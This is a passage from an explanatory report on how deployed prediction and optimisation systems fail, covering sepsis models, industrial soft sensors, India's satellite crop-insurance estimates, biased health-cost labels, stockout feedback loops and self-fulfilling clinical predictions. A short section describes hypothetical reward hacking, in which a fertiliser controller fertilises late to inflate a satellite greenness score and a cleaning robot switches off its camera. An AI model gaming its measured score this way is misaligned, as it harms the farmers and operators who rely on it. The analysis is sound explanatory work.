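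The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital train the model on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But the same score still meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have had to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

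In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. Changing the definition affected the AUC almost as much as changing the hospital in the four-system study. They found no decline in performance from March to August 2024, although the training data had ended in May 2023. That is encouraging, but those months included no disruption comparable to a pandemic.

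### Estimating what nobody measures

Operators of industrial plants often need to know a quantity they can't measure continuously, such as the concentration of a slurry. A soft sensor is software that estimates such a quantity from other measurements. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025) notes that soft sensors are especially useful where a plant has no complete physical model but plenty of operating records.

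Zong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation*, built a test around a 50-metre tank in Nanjing, China, where waste slurry from a mineral plant settles. The soft sensor estimates how concentrated the slurry is at the outlet, using the incoming flow, two pressures and two other signals. The researchers trained seven types of model on normal running only, then tested them under changed conditions. The results for two of them, as average errors in the paper's scaled units, were:

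| Condition | Example | Boosted decision trees | Recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Small variations in feed | 0.047 | 0.027 |
| Visible change | Sustained high load | 0.059 | 0.672 |
| Faulty measurement | Biased pressure sensor | 0.051 | 2.341 |
| Hidden change | Different slurry properties | 23.128 | 22.957 |

The choice of model mattered a great deal for visible changes and faulty measurements, both of which the decision trees handled almost perfectly. It made practically no difference for hidden changes, where all seven types had errors between 22.8 and 24.4, hundreds of times the error of these two models in normal running. Hidden changes, such as the heavier rock, barely show in the five inputs, and a more sophisticated network can't recover information that its inputs don't contain.

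### Detecting the change

The usual way to detect drift is to compare recent inputs with those the model learned from. One standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of old readings at or below each possible value with the share of new ones. If the largest difference is bigger than chance would explain, the software raises an alarm.

Such a test would detect nothing in the greenhouse log, where the reading stays at 22. It would also need data on the heater's power. A comparison with recent readings can also miss slow drift. The anomaly detector in Vakhnovskyi's system learns what is normal from the last 14 days. A thermometer that drifts by two degrees in a year moves by only 0.08 °C in that time, which is less than its rated accuracy of 0.1 °C. The system therefore relies on comparing neighbouring sensors to detect drift.

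A change in the relation between x and y is harder to detect, because a test on inputs examines only p(x). If the rock becomes heavier while the pressures keep their usual pattern, p(x) does not change, and the test will raise alarms only at its usual false alarm rate, however much data it has. To find the change, someone has to measure y, for instance by sending slurry samples to a laboratory and comparing the results with the model's estimates. That takes hours or days in a plant, and far longer where the outcome is a harvest.

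An input test at the Nanjing tank would easily detect a sustained high load, even though that load hardly affected the decision trees. It would probably miss the hidden changes, which ruined every model's estimates.

Out-of-distribution detection applies the same idea to single inputs. The software measures how much a new photograph differs from the training photographs, usually by comparing the network's internal responses to them, and sends unfamiliar ones to a person. This could stop a laboratory-trained leaf model from making confident wrong diagnoses in a field, but it would do so by rejecting most of the photographs, leaving the farmer with hardly any diagnoses. Like a drift test, it can't detect that the correct answer for a familiar input has changed.

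Another approach is for the model to report how sure it is. A model's uncertainty is calibrated if, among the cases it gives a 30% risk, about 30% turn out to have the condition. Calibration holds for a particular group of patients, and it can fail if the disease becomes more or less common.

In the four-system sepsis study, 6.4% of visits at Oregon Health & Science University involved sepsis. The alert caught 60% of those cases and wrongly flagged 12% of other patients, so about one alert in four was right. Suppose an alert with the same error rates ran at MetroHealth in Ohio, where the sepsis rate was 1.8%. Of every 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 11 and wrongly flag 118, so about one alert in twelve would be right. A model that still reported a one-in-four risk would badly overstate the risk, even though it could tell patients with sepsis from those without it as well as before.

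### Correcting for it

*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes two common ways to keep a soft sensor up to date. A plant can retrain it on a schedule, such as weekly, or only after errors or a drift statistic have stayed above a limit for several periods in a row. The right choice depends on how fast the process drifts, when engineers service the sensors and how many laboratory results are available.

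Some methods for adapting a model need no new outcomes. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) lists several for images, including one that uses the new photographs to recalculate the averages a network uses to standardise its internal signals. This can help when a different camera makes every picture darker, but it can't correct the network's diagnosis when the same spots now indicate another disease.

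Correcting an instrument from its own readings is risky too. In *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift*, Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024) studied cheap carbon dioxide sensors in a long field experiment. They found that ignoring real changes in the air can lead to a bad misjudgment of how far a sensor has drifted, and then to a wrong calibration. An automatic correction that makes this mistake could make an accurate sensor inaccurate.

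Zong and colleagues tried to use what staff at the Nanjing tank already know. A language model reads shift logs and maintenance records and infers what kind of change has probably happened. Separate software combines this inference with delayed laboratory results and process signals, and makes a limited correction to the soft sensor's estimate. The soft sensor's original model is unchanged, so the plant does not have to approve it again.

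The method cut the error on hidden changes by about 20%, but the language model contributed very little of this. With the recurrent network, the laboratory results and process signals alone reduced the error from 23.0 to 18.5, and adding the language model's judgement reduced it to 18.3.

The built-in limits on corrections had a much larger effect. The software makes smaller corrections when its uncertainty is high or when conditions look unlike anything in its training. Without these limits, the error on hidden changes fell to 5.3, but the error on visible changes rose by about a third. The limits therefore prevented most of the possible improvement on hidden changes, where it was needed. An engineer might still want them, because a large correction in the wrong direction could be worse than a familiar error.

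### When someone can see the mistake

Chatbots also face changed surroundings when people ask about events after their training or write in dialects that were rare in it. Readers can often see that an answer makes no sense, misses the question or contradicts the document on the screen. They do miss errors, especially on unfamiliar subjects, but they can ask for a source or look the answer up. A soft sensor, by contrast, gives only a number, and the plant installed it because there was no continuous measurement to compare that number with.

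The other difference is that a content filter can't correct a physical action after the fact, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of models that control robots. One misperception can also lead to further errors in a series of actions.

A leaf-disease app falls somewhere in between. Farmers use it because they may not know which disease is on the leaf. But Nalwanga and colleagues' model names the crop before the disease, and in field photographs it often got the crop wrong. A farmer whose app calls a tomato plant a grapevine knows not to trust the diagnosis. If a sprayer's cameras made a similar mistake, a nozzle would simply open or stay shut, and the farmer might not find out until the weeds had grown.

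## What happens when the measured target is not the real goal?

An AI system with accurate sensors and familiar surroundings can still do harm, because the quantity it measures or maximises is a proxy for the goal that matters. In farming, one proxy is often used to estimate another. A satellite records how green a field is, and a model estimates yield from that. Yield is itself a proxy, since a farmer needs profit and soil that will still bear crops in twenty years, and people downstream want clean water. A better satellite would make the yield estimate more accurate without making yield a better measure of profit.

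### The last 24 kilograms of nitrogen

Made-up numbers show how the gap between yield and profit arises. Suppose that a wheat field's yield, in tonnes per hectare, depends on the nitrogen fertiliser N, in kilograms per hectare:

yield = 4 + 0.05N − 0.000125N²

Grain sells for €200 a tonne and nitrogen costs €1.20 a kilogram. A program that maximises yield recommends 200 kg, the point at which another kilogram adds no grain. Profit peaks earlier, where another kilogram of nitrogen brings in exactly what it costs:

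€200 × (0.05 − 0.00025N) = €1.20, so N = 176

Raising nitrogen from 176 to 200 kg a hectare adds only 72 kg of grain. The extra grain sells for €14.40 and the extra nitrogen costs €28.80, so the farmer loses €14.40 a hectare. Some of the extra 24 kg of nitrogen may also wash into streams.

Profit leaves things out too. Suppose that each kilogram of nitrogen does €1 of damage to water and air. Counting only grain sales and nitrogen costs, the three possible goals compare like this:

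| What the program maximises | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Farmer's profit (€/ha) | Profit minus damage (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 200 | 9.00 | 1,560.00 | 1,360.00 |
| Profit | 176 | 8.93 | 1,574.40 | 1,398.40 |
| Profit minus damage | 156 | 8.76 | 1,564.40 | 1,408.40 |

Cutting from 176 to 156 kg costs the farmer €10 a hectare and prevents €20 of damage. A program that correctly maximises the farmer's profit won't recommend the cut unless a tax or rule makes the farmer bear the cost of the damage. The table doesn't include the condition of the soil.

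Maximising yield instead of profit costs the farmer less than 1% of profit, so yield is a tolerable guide at these prices. But if the price of nitrogen doubled to €2.40 a kilogram, profit would peak at 152 kg and the program would still recommend 200 kg, because its objective contains no prices. The loss would be four times as large, at €57.60 a hectare.

### Wrong target or gamed measurement?

The yield-maximiser raises the real yield, as its designers intended, so it is not reward hacking. The fault lies with whoever misspecified the objective by leaving out prices, and the remedy is to rewrite it. Given profit to maximise, the same program recommends 176 kg.

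Suppose a company trains a fertiliser controller to maximise the satellite's estimate of yield. Nitrogen makes leaves greener, so the controller might learn to fertilise late in the season, when the crop can still turn green but can no longer produce much more grain. This would raise the estimate without increasing the harvest. It would be reward hacking, because greenness was a fair guide to yield only until the controller began optimising for it. Adding the price of nitrogen to the objective would weaken the incentive to fertilise late but not remove it. The company would need a measurement that the controller can't inflate, such as the weight of the harvested grain, or a hard limit on late fertilising.

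One way to tell a mistaken specification from reward hacking is to imagine a weaker optimiser. A mistaken specification is there from the first day, however badly the system performs, while reward hacking gets worse as the system gets better at raising its score. The two can overlap, because an objective that a system can hack was also badly specified. The cleaning robot that switches off its own camera could be an example of either. But the distinction helps in deciding whether to change the target or protect the measurement first.

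### How a satellite estimate becomes an insurance payment

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), has tested the gap between greenness and yield on a very large scale. The scheme mainly pays by area, so insured farmers receive a payment if the average yield in their village-sized unit falls below a threshold. Officials have traditionally measured that average with crop-cutting experiments, in which they pick fields at random, harvest a small plot in each and weigh the crop. Mahaur and Khurana (2026), in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, put the number of these experiments at more than a million a year.

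In 2023 the agriculture ministry introduced YES-TECH, which estimates yields from satellite data, weather and models. The ministry wanted to rely less on the manual system over time and recommended giving the modelled yield a weight of at least 30%, according to the Mahalanobis National Crop Forecast Centre's *Invitation for Expression of Interest (EoI) for Empanelment of agencies* (2023). Several states chose 30% and others 40%, but Madhya Pradesh, a big soybean and wheat state, went straight to 100% for the crops it included.

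The estimate enters the payment through this formula:

payment = (threshold yield − actual yield) ÷ threshold yield × sum insured

The threshold is the average yield from the best five of the last seven years, multiplied by a coverage level such as 90%. In an example from Mahaur and Khurana, the threshold is 999 kg per hectare, the actual yield is 750 kg and the sum insured is ₹42,000, so the farmer receives about ₹10,468 per hectare.

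Because the formula subtracts one yield from another, it magnifies errors. An expert committee found an error margin of 20% for most areas, according to APSAC's *Training Workshop to PMFBY Stake holders* (2023). If the model overestimates the yield in the example by 20%, at 900 kg, the payment drops to ₹4,162, a cut of 60%. If it overestimates by a third, the farmer gets nothing. A 20% underestimate raises the payment by 60%. In a state that gives the model a weight of 30% and takes the rest of the estimate from accurate crop cutting, the 20% overestimate would cut the payment by only 18%.

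Whether an estimate is good enough depends on how it is used. In the nitrogen example, a model that always overestimated yield by 20% would do no harm, because the yield curve would still peak at 200 kg.

### How far apart are the satellites and the scales?

Slides on Madhya Pradesh, the Centre for Science and Environment's *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, compare modelled yields with crop-cutting yields in thousands of village-level units:

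| Crop and season | Units compared | Within 20% of each other | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean, monsoon 2024 | 5,266 | 29.6% | 43.7% |
| Irrigated paddy, monsoon 2024 | 4,941 | 47.4% | 70.2% |
| Irrigated wheat, winter 2023–24 | 21,086 | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Gram (chickpea), winter 2023–24 | 7,873 | 64.7% | 80.0% |

The soybean results are worst in some of the places where farmers have complained most. The two yields were within 20% of each other in only 7% of units in the group of districts that includes Bhopal and Vidisha, and in 20% of units in the group that includes Sehore. In most units of the Bhopal group, the yields differed by more than 40% in one direction, while in nearly half the units of the Sehore group they differed by more than 40% in the other.

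People also dispute the crop-cutting yields, so these figures are not error rates for the satellite model. As with the two thermometers in the greenhouse, the disagreement doesn't show which measurement is wrong. Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate* (2026) reports that Vinaykumar Awate, a senior agriculture official in Maharashtra, described similar gaps there and asked for independent analysis. Haryana's remote-sensing agency, HARSAC, gives an accuracy of 75% to 95% in *GeoSpatial Technology for Crop yield Estimation (YES-TECH)* (2026).

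There is a physical reason to expect trouble with soybean. One type of YES-TECH model calculates how much plant matter a field has produced from the sunlight that the leaves absorb, with corrections for drought and temperature. It then computes

yield = plant matter × harvest index,

where the harvest index is the share of the plant's dry weight that is grain. The satellite provides information about the leaves, while the harvest index comes from field measurements for the whole district. When pods form without beans, the true harvest index in that field collapses, but the leaves can look normal and the model keeps using the district's figure.

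Madhya Pradesh uses machine learning for soybean instead, because monsoon clouds hide the fields from ordinary satellite cameras. Its models combine radar, rainfall and other data and learn from past crop-cutting yields. Radar responds to the shape and wetness of the plants, so it is unlikely to reveal empty pods either, although the rainfall data may offer a clue. A farmer near Bhopal told Mahaur and Khurana about soybean that looked lush until the harvest showed the pods were empty, and a local agriculture officer confirmed several such cases. State officials replied that seed varieties and farm management were the likelier cause, which may explain the empty pods but doesn't show that the model's yield estimates reflected the loss.

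Some complaints concern a different substitution, the use of the village's yield in place of the farmer's own. A farmer in Khamaliya, a village in Sehore, described a herd of deer ruining the crops and asked, "What will the satellite do in that case?" A soybean unit in Madhya Pradesh has at least 50 hectares of the crop, so if deer destroy two hectares, the unit's average falls by at most 4%. With 90% coverage, the farmer might get no payment even if that average were measured perfectly, and crop cutting had the same problem.

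### Why did the payments fall?

Total monsoon-season claims paid in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha fell from about ₹2.18 billion in 2018 to ₹552 million in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Beyond the lens* (2026). Farmers and unions in several districts protested in 2024–25. Makhan Singh Mewada, a Khamaliya farmer, told the magazine that "the satellites they use cannot see what eyes can." He lost more than a third of his soybean in 2025 and was still waiting for a payment or any news a year later.

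Insurers and the state's technology agency instead blame the old system, in which they say influential farmers got officials to record low yields in the crop-cutting experiments. This raised the farmers' payments at the time but lowered the threshold for later years. In the second example from Mahaur and Khurana, a history of low recorded yields lowers the threshold from 999 kg to 762.3 kg. The payout for a 750 kg harvest is then about ₹678 a hectare instead of ₹10,468, even if the satellite estimate is perfect.

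Insurers benefit from low claims, so their word alone would not be enough evidence. But smallholders, who had no obvious reason to defend the insurers, gave Mahaur and Khurana much the same account, and district officials agreed that manipulation had been common. The timing also suggests that satellite estimates were not the main cause of the drop in claims. Soybean claims per insured hectare fell by 78% between 2020 and 2021, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, but Madhya Pradesh didn't start using satellite estimates until the monsoon season of 2022. In 2024, claims per hectare were slightly higher than in 2021.

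If that account is right, people were doing something very like reward hacking. Crop-cutting results determined payments, so those with influence pushed the results down. The satellite model gains nothing from high or low payments. Its errors come from information missing from its inputs and from its training data, which includes the manipulated yields. The model has made the old manipulation harder, but people can still influence the process. Insurers run their own yield models, and the state's agency sometimes takes their results into account after discussions. As a safeguard, states must declare their choice of model at the start of the season, before anyone knows which model would produce the smallest bill.

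State officials expect claims to become more accurate as the models train on their own past yield estimates, and they are partly right. The payment formula now compares a modelled yield with a threshold still based largely on crop cutting. Once both come from the same model, an error of a constant percentage will cancel out. But an error confined to one bad year, such as a season of empty pods, won't cancel, and training on past estimates gives the model no new information about what is inside a pod.

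The government has defended the technology while criticising the payments. It told the Parliament of India that nobody had reported a dispute over the 2023 monsoon season. In November 2025 the agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, called claims of ₹1, ₹3 or ₹5 "a mockery of farmers" and ordered field investigations (Ommcom News, *Strict Orders Issued To Speed Up Farmers’ Crop Insurance Claims*, 2025). Some of the cases were in Sehore, in his own constituency. The formula can produce such sums without an arithmetic error. For example, an estimate 0.1 kg below a threshold of 762.3 kg pays about ₹5.50 a hectare. Down To Earth's *When crop insurance fails farmers* describes a case from Maharashtra that is harder to excuse. A farmer whose whole paddy crop had flooded received ₹2.30, and the reason given was "insufficient loss" on satellite imagery.

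In August 2026 the government's Press Information Bureau (2026) still credited YES-TECH with faster and fairer settlement. There is good evidence that settlement is faster, as many wheat and paddy farmers told Mahaur and Khurana that they were pleased to be paid on time. The 2026 monsoon season is now a harder test of whether it is fairer. Business Standard's *Crop insurance claims set for multi-year high as weather losses mount* (2026) reports that insurers expect the season's claims to exceed premiums after long dry spells, and that Madhya Pradesh is among the affected states. The models may cope better with drought than with empty pods, because drought often shows in the leaves.

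### Cost in place of medical need

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one widely used product. It predicted the cost of each patient's care for the coming year without using race as an input, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need.

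The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' actual health. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted cost about equally well for both groups. However, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so a correct forecast of cost understated their need.

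Even a perfect forecast of cost would have had the same bias, so the researchers trained new models on the same data and changed only the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost. On a national dataset, this label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

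This is an almost pure case of mistaken specification, because the model only made predictions and did not search for ways to raise a score. Cost was a tempting label because insurers already record it for everyone. It would be a reasonable label if the programme's only purpose were to save money.

### Overbooking the patients least likely to come

A clinic that expects some patients to miss their appointments can book two people into one slot. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* describes how software does this. A model predicts each patient's risk of not showing up, and a scheduler puts those most likely to miss their appointments into the overbooked slots. The scheduler minimises a weighted sum of all patients' waiting time and the provider's idle time and overtime.

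Suppose two patients share the nine o'clock slot and each has a 50% chance of coming. Exactly one will come half the time, and both will come a quarter of the time. This is efficient for the clinic. But a patient who comes has a 50% chance of finding that the other has come too, a risk she wouldn't face with a slot to herself. Patients who get there despite a bad bus connection may therefore wait longer because the clinic predicted that they might not come.

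If most of the high-risk patients belong to one racial group, that group does most of the waiting. INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021) reports that studies have found Black patients can wait 30% longer than others, though that figure covers scheduling in general, not only predictive software.

Unlike the cost model, the scheduler is an optimiser, and it finds the arrangement that puts one group in the bad slots. This arrangement really does reduce total waiting and idle time, so the scheduler isn't hacking its objective. The objective includes total waiting time but not who waits. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds racial disparity to the quantities that the scheduler minimises. In tests on simulated and real data, this removed the disparity with no significant increase in scheduling cost,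 according to the abstract in The Living Library. This suggests that several other schedules were nearly as efficient as the unfair one, and that the original objective did not favour the fairer ones.

### Pace targets in warehouses

Warehouse managers often measure useful work by the number of items a worker handles in an hour. That number doesn't include injuries, and strained backs and wrists may take months to develop.

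The best-known evidence concerns Amazon. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*. They found that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. They also reported that two internal studies, Project Soteria and Project Elderwand, had linked faster work to more injuries, and that Amazon had rejected changes the studies proposed. Amazon called the report selective and outdated, and said that Soteria's analysis was flawed, that the company doesn't use fixed quotas, and that its recorded injury rate in the US had fallen by 28% since 2019. The comparison with the industry average can't isolate the effect of pace, because warehouses differ in what they handle and how carefully they record injuries.

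It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran) linked robots in Amazon's warehouses to about 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones. This would make sense if the robots save workers some walking and heavy work but leave them repeating the same movements faster. Software also enforces the pace. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system automatically generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity. The company said managers could override it. None of this requires machine learning. A foreman with a stopwatch could set the same target, but couldn't time every worker all day. The managers who choose the target and the penalty for missing it bear most of the responsibility.

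As with the crop cutting, people are the ones who game the target. A worker who stretches for a high shelf instead of using the stepladder raises the hourly count but defeats its purpose and risks injury. Adding injuries to the target to fix this gives managers and workers a reason not to report them. A limit on the pace of work is harder to game.

### When a rough measure is good enough

It is hard to make an AI system pursue the real goal instead of a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that a farmer or a patient cares about, and a system with a vague goal is hard to check. Even the number of chronic conditions, which worked much better than cost for Obermeyer and colleagues, is a proxy for need. It doesn't reflect how severe each condition is, and it leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

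A crude measure can also be safer because it is crude. Paying by the village average is unfair to the farmer with the deer, but it means that a farmer gains almost nothing by neglecting one field to collect insurance. Crop cutting is closer to the real goal than any satellite measurement because it weighs actual grain, but people manipulated it anyway. At a panel in May 2026, speakers from government and the insurance industry discussed whether this made satellites the better choice. Down To Earth reported that some felt the technology was the "lesser evil" because its errors were smaller than those of manual crop cutting. The reasoning is sound, but the disagreements over soybean make that claim hard to accept without an independent measurement.

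Where a proxy's error falls matters more than its size. Most farms could absorb a loss of €14.40 a hectare from too much nitrogen. The cost label did more harm, even though the model forecast cost well, because its errors kept falling on the same people.

Direct measurements can supplement a proxy. Madhya Pradesh still carries out around 300 to 400 special crop-cutting experiments in major crop-growing districts, according to the Centre for Science and Environment. That is too few to set the payment for every village. But if people with no stake in the claims chose the fields at random and weighed the grain, a sample of that size could show whether the satellite estimates for soybean are too high, and by roughly how much.

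## What happens when results are slow and decisions shape the data?

A trustworthy measurement can still arrive too late to correct an AI system. Crop cutting measures yield by weighing grain, but only at harvest, after the season's decisions have been made. The system's decisions can also change the data people would use to judge it. If it orders too little of a product and the shelf is empty, the sales data won't show how many more customers wanted to buy it.

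The wait for a result varies widely. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the online grocer Dingdong, which promises delivery within 30 minutes and so soon knows whether an order was late. A hospital that predicts readmissions within 30 days, as in *Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict 30-Day Re-Admissions*, has to wait a month after each patient goes home to check its prediction. The last column below shows roughly how many times a year a developer could make a change, wait for the result and try again.

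| Task | Result | Wait | Attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | A rater's preference | About a minute | 500,000 |
| Grocery delivery | On time or late | 30 minutes | 17,500 |
| Intensive care | Death or kidney injury within five days | 5 days | 73 |
| Hospital discharge | Readmission within 30 days | 30 days | 12 |
| Crop | Harvest | A season | 1 or 2 |
| Machine | Failure | Months or years | Often less than 1 |

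A rating also belongs to a single reply, whereas a harvest is one result for a whole season of sowing, watering and spraying.

Machine failures are rare as well as slow to appear. At European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany, researchers trained a model to predict faults in vacuum pumps. Its F1 score for one class of pump fell from 91 to 83 out of 100 once it was in use. *Towards data-driven predictive maintenance for vacuum ion pumps at European XFEL* attributes the drop to the small number of training examples of the rarer class. Good maintenance makes the shortage worse, because replacing a worn pump in time prevents a failure that would have been recorded in the data.

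### How many fields would it take?

Suppose a fault in a fertiliser controller costs farmers 3% of their yield. To find it, the manufacturer compares fields that use the controller with fields that don't. Yields differ between fields for many other reasons, with a standard deviation of 15%. The number of fields needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ 3)² = 392.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real loss of this size. Because the formula squares the last ratio, detecting a loss half as large, 1.5%, would take four times as many fields, or 1,568 per group. A panel of raters couldn't detect the loss sooner, because they can't see the harvest in advance.

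The manufacturer could use fewer fields by splitting each one and running the controller on only one half. If the yields of the two halves have a correlation of 0.8, about 79 split fields are enough.

Extra fields don't help with the weather, because all the fields in a region share it. Comparing this year's yields with last year's would confuse the controller's effect with that of a drought. Comparing fields within the same year avoids this, but the result may apply only to that year. Suppose the fault matters more in dry years, so that the loss averages 3% but varies between seasons with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For the same 80% chance of detection, the standard error has to be no more than 3 ÷ 2.8, or 1.07 points. Even with unlimited fields, it can't fall below

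2 ÷ √(number of seasons).

The trial therefore needs at least four seasons. By then the manufacturer will probably have changed the software several times.

### Empty shelves

A shop's customers want 100 bottles of shampoo a day on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The shop stocks 100 bottles a day in the first period, then sets the daily stock for the next period to the average daily sales it recorded. Customers want more than 100 bottles on half the days, but the shop never records more than 100 sales because it runs out. Average sales are therefore about 92, which becomes the new daily stock.

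| Period | Daily stock | Days sold out | Average recorded sales | Average demand missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 92 | 66% | 87 | 13 |
| 3 | 87 | 74% | 84 | 16 |
| 11 | 74 | 91% | 73 | 27 |

Anyone who checked the forecasts against recorded sales would think they were improving. The average error falls from 8 bottles a day to less than 1, because the shop now sells exactly what it stocks on nine days in ten.

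Real shops usually hold some spare stock, which can stop the decline. If this shop stocked 20 bottles more than its average sales each time, its stock would settle at about 118 bottles and it would sell out on 18% of days.

Hidden demand is still a problem in practice. Wang and colleagues published hourly records of 863 perishable products from 898 of Dingdong's stores. After the morning delivery, fewer than 2% of products are usually out of stock, but by 8 p.m. the figure reaches 26%, so evening sales understate demand. Forecasts trained on the raw sales were 7.37% too low on average. When the researchers first estimated the missing sales from the time of day, weather and promotions, the bias almost disappeared. Nobody had recorded real demand during stockouts, so they tested the models by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock and checking whether the models could recover them.

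Airlines can face a similar problem. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how wrong assumptions about customers can make full-fare sales and revenue fall over time. An earlier version (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) gives an example with 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a discount fare of 0.7. The airline should reserve seats for full-fare passengers until the chance of selling the next one at full fare drops to 70%, because below that a certain sale at 0.7 is worth more.

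The airline assumes that each passenger wants one particular fare, but a third will pay full fare only if no discount seats are left. When the airline sells more discount seats, these passengers take them, and full-fare sales fall. The airline concludes that fewer people want full-fare tickets and reserves fewer full-fare seats on the next flight. The best number to reserve is 95. The airline's original, mistaken model would have reserved 70, but updating it after every flight drives the number down to the worst possible value, because each flight's data came from the previous bad decision. By a rough calculation from the example's averages, revenue per flight drops from over 95 to about 70.

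### When a correct warning looks like a mistake

Hospital predictions can affect their own data in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. A doctor sees a correct warning and gives the patient fluids and a steroid. The patient's blood pressure never drops, so the warning looks the same as a false alarm in the records.

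Suppose the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop low blood pressure without treatment. If early treatment prevents half of those cases, the records show 20 cases among 100 warnings. The warnings look half as accurate as they were, and a model retrained on these records estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts stop and the number of cases returns to 40.

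Doctors' decisions may already be shaping the data behind a national risk score. Family doctors in Scotland see a score called SPARRA, which estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version and notes that doctors may already be acting on the old version's scores. Any admission they prevent would appear in the new model's training data as a high-risk patient who stayed out of hospital.

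### When a prediction makes itself come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In an example from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), a hospital wants to give fewer cancer patients radiotherapy near the end of life because the treatment has side effects. It trains a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best chances. The hospital therefore stops treating fast-growing tumours, which have the worst outlook but respond best to radiotherapy.

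Here is how that might look with made-up numbers and equal numbers of patients in each group:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival when the hospital treats everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Six-month survival when it follows the model | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model correctly predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours had worse chances of survival. Acting on that prediction kills 20 more of every 100 of these patients within six months, but it also raises the model's AUC, the usual measure of how well it separates survivors from others. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

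The researchers then worked out when a rise in AUC is good news. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* does this for a simple case, in which the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Before the model, doctors treated | With the model, they treat | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
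|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

In their numerical experiments, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some harmful cases, even without unusually strong treatment effects. The last row also means that a hospital could withdraw a useful warning system because its AUC fell when patients' outcomes improved.

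Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is no safer as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if such a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed outcomes. Either doctors treat every group as before, or they have changed treatment only for groups where the change has no effect. If treatment cuts a group's risk from 40% to 20%, a model that still predicts 40% is no longer calibrated. A hospital that requires models to stay calibrated after adoption would therefore reject every model that improves outcomes.

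### Retraining on altered records

The standard response when a model's performance declines is to retrain it on recent data, but this can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give an example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that certain transplant patients with severe lung failure have a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so these patients don't get it and die. The retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will contain no survivors because none of these patients receive it.

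Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated how repeated use affects hospital models, using records from 130,000 intensive care patients. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict deaths and applied it to the next. They then changed the records so that some patients whom the model had correctly flagged survived, as if doctors had saved them, and retrained the model on the altered records.

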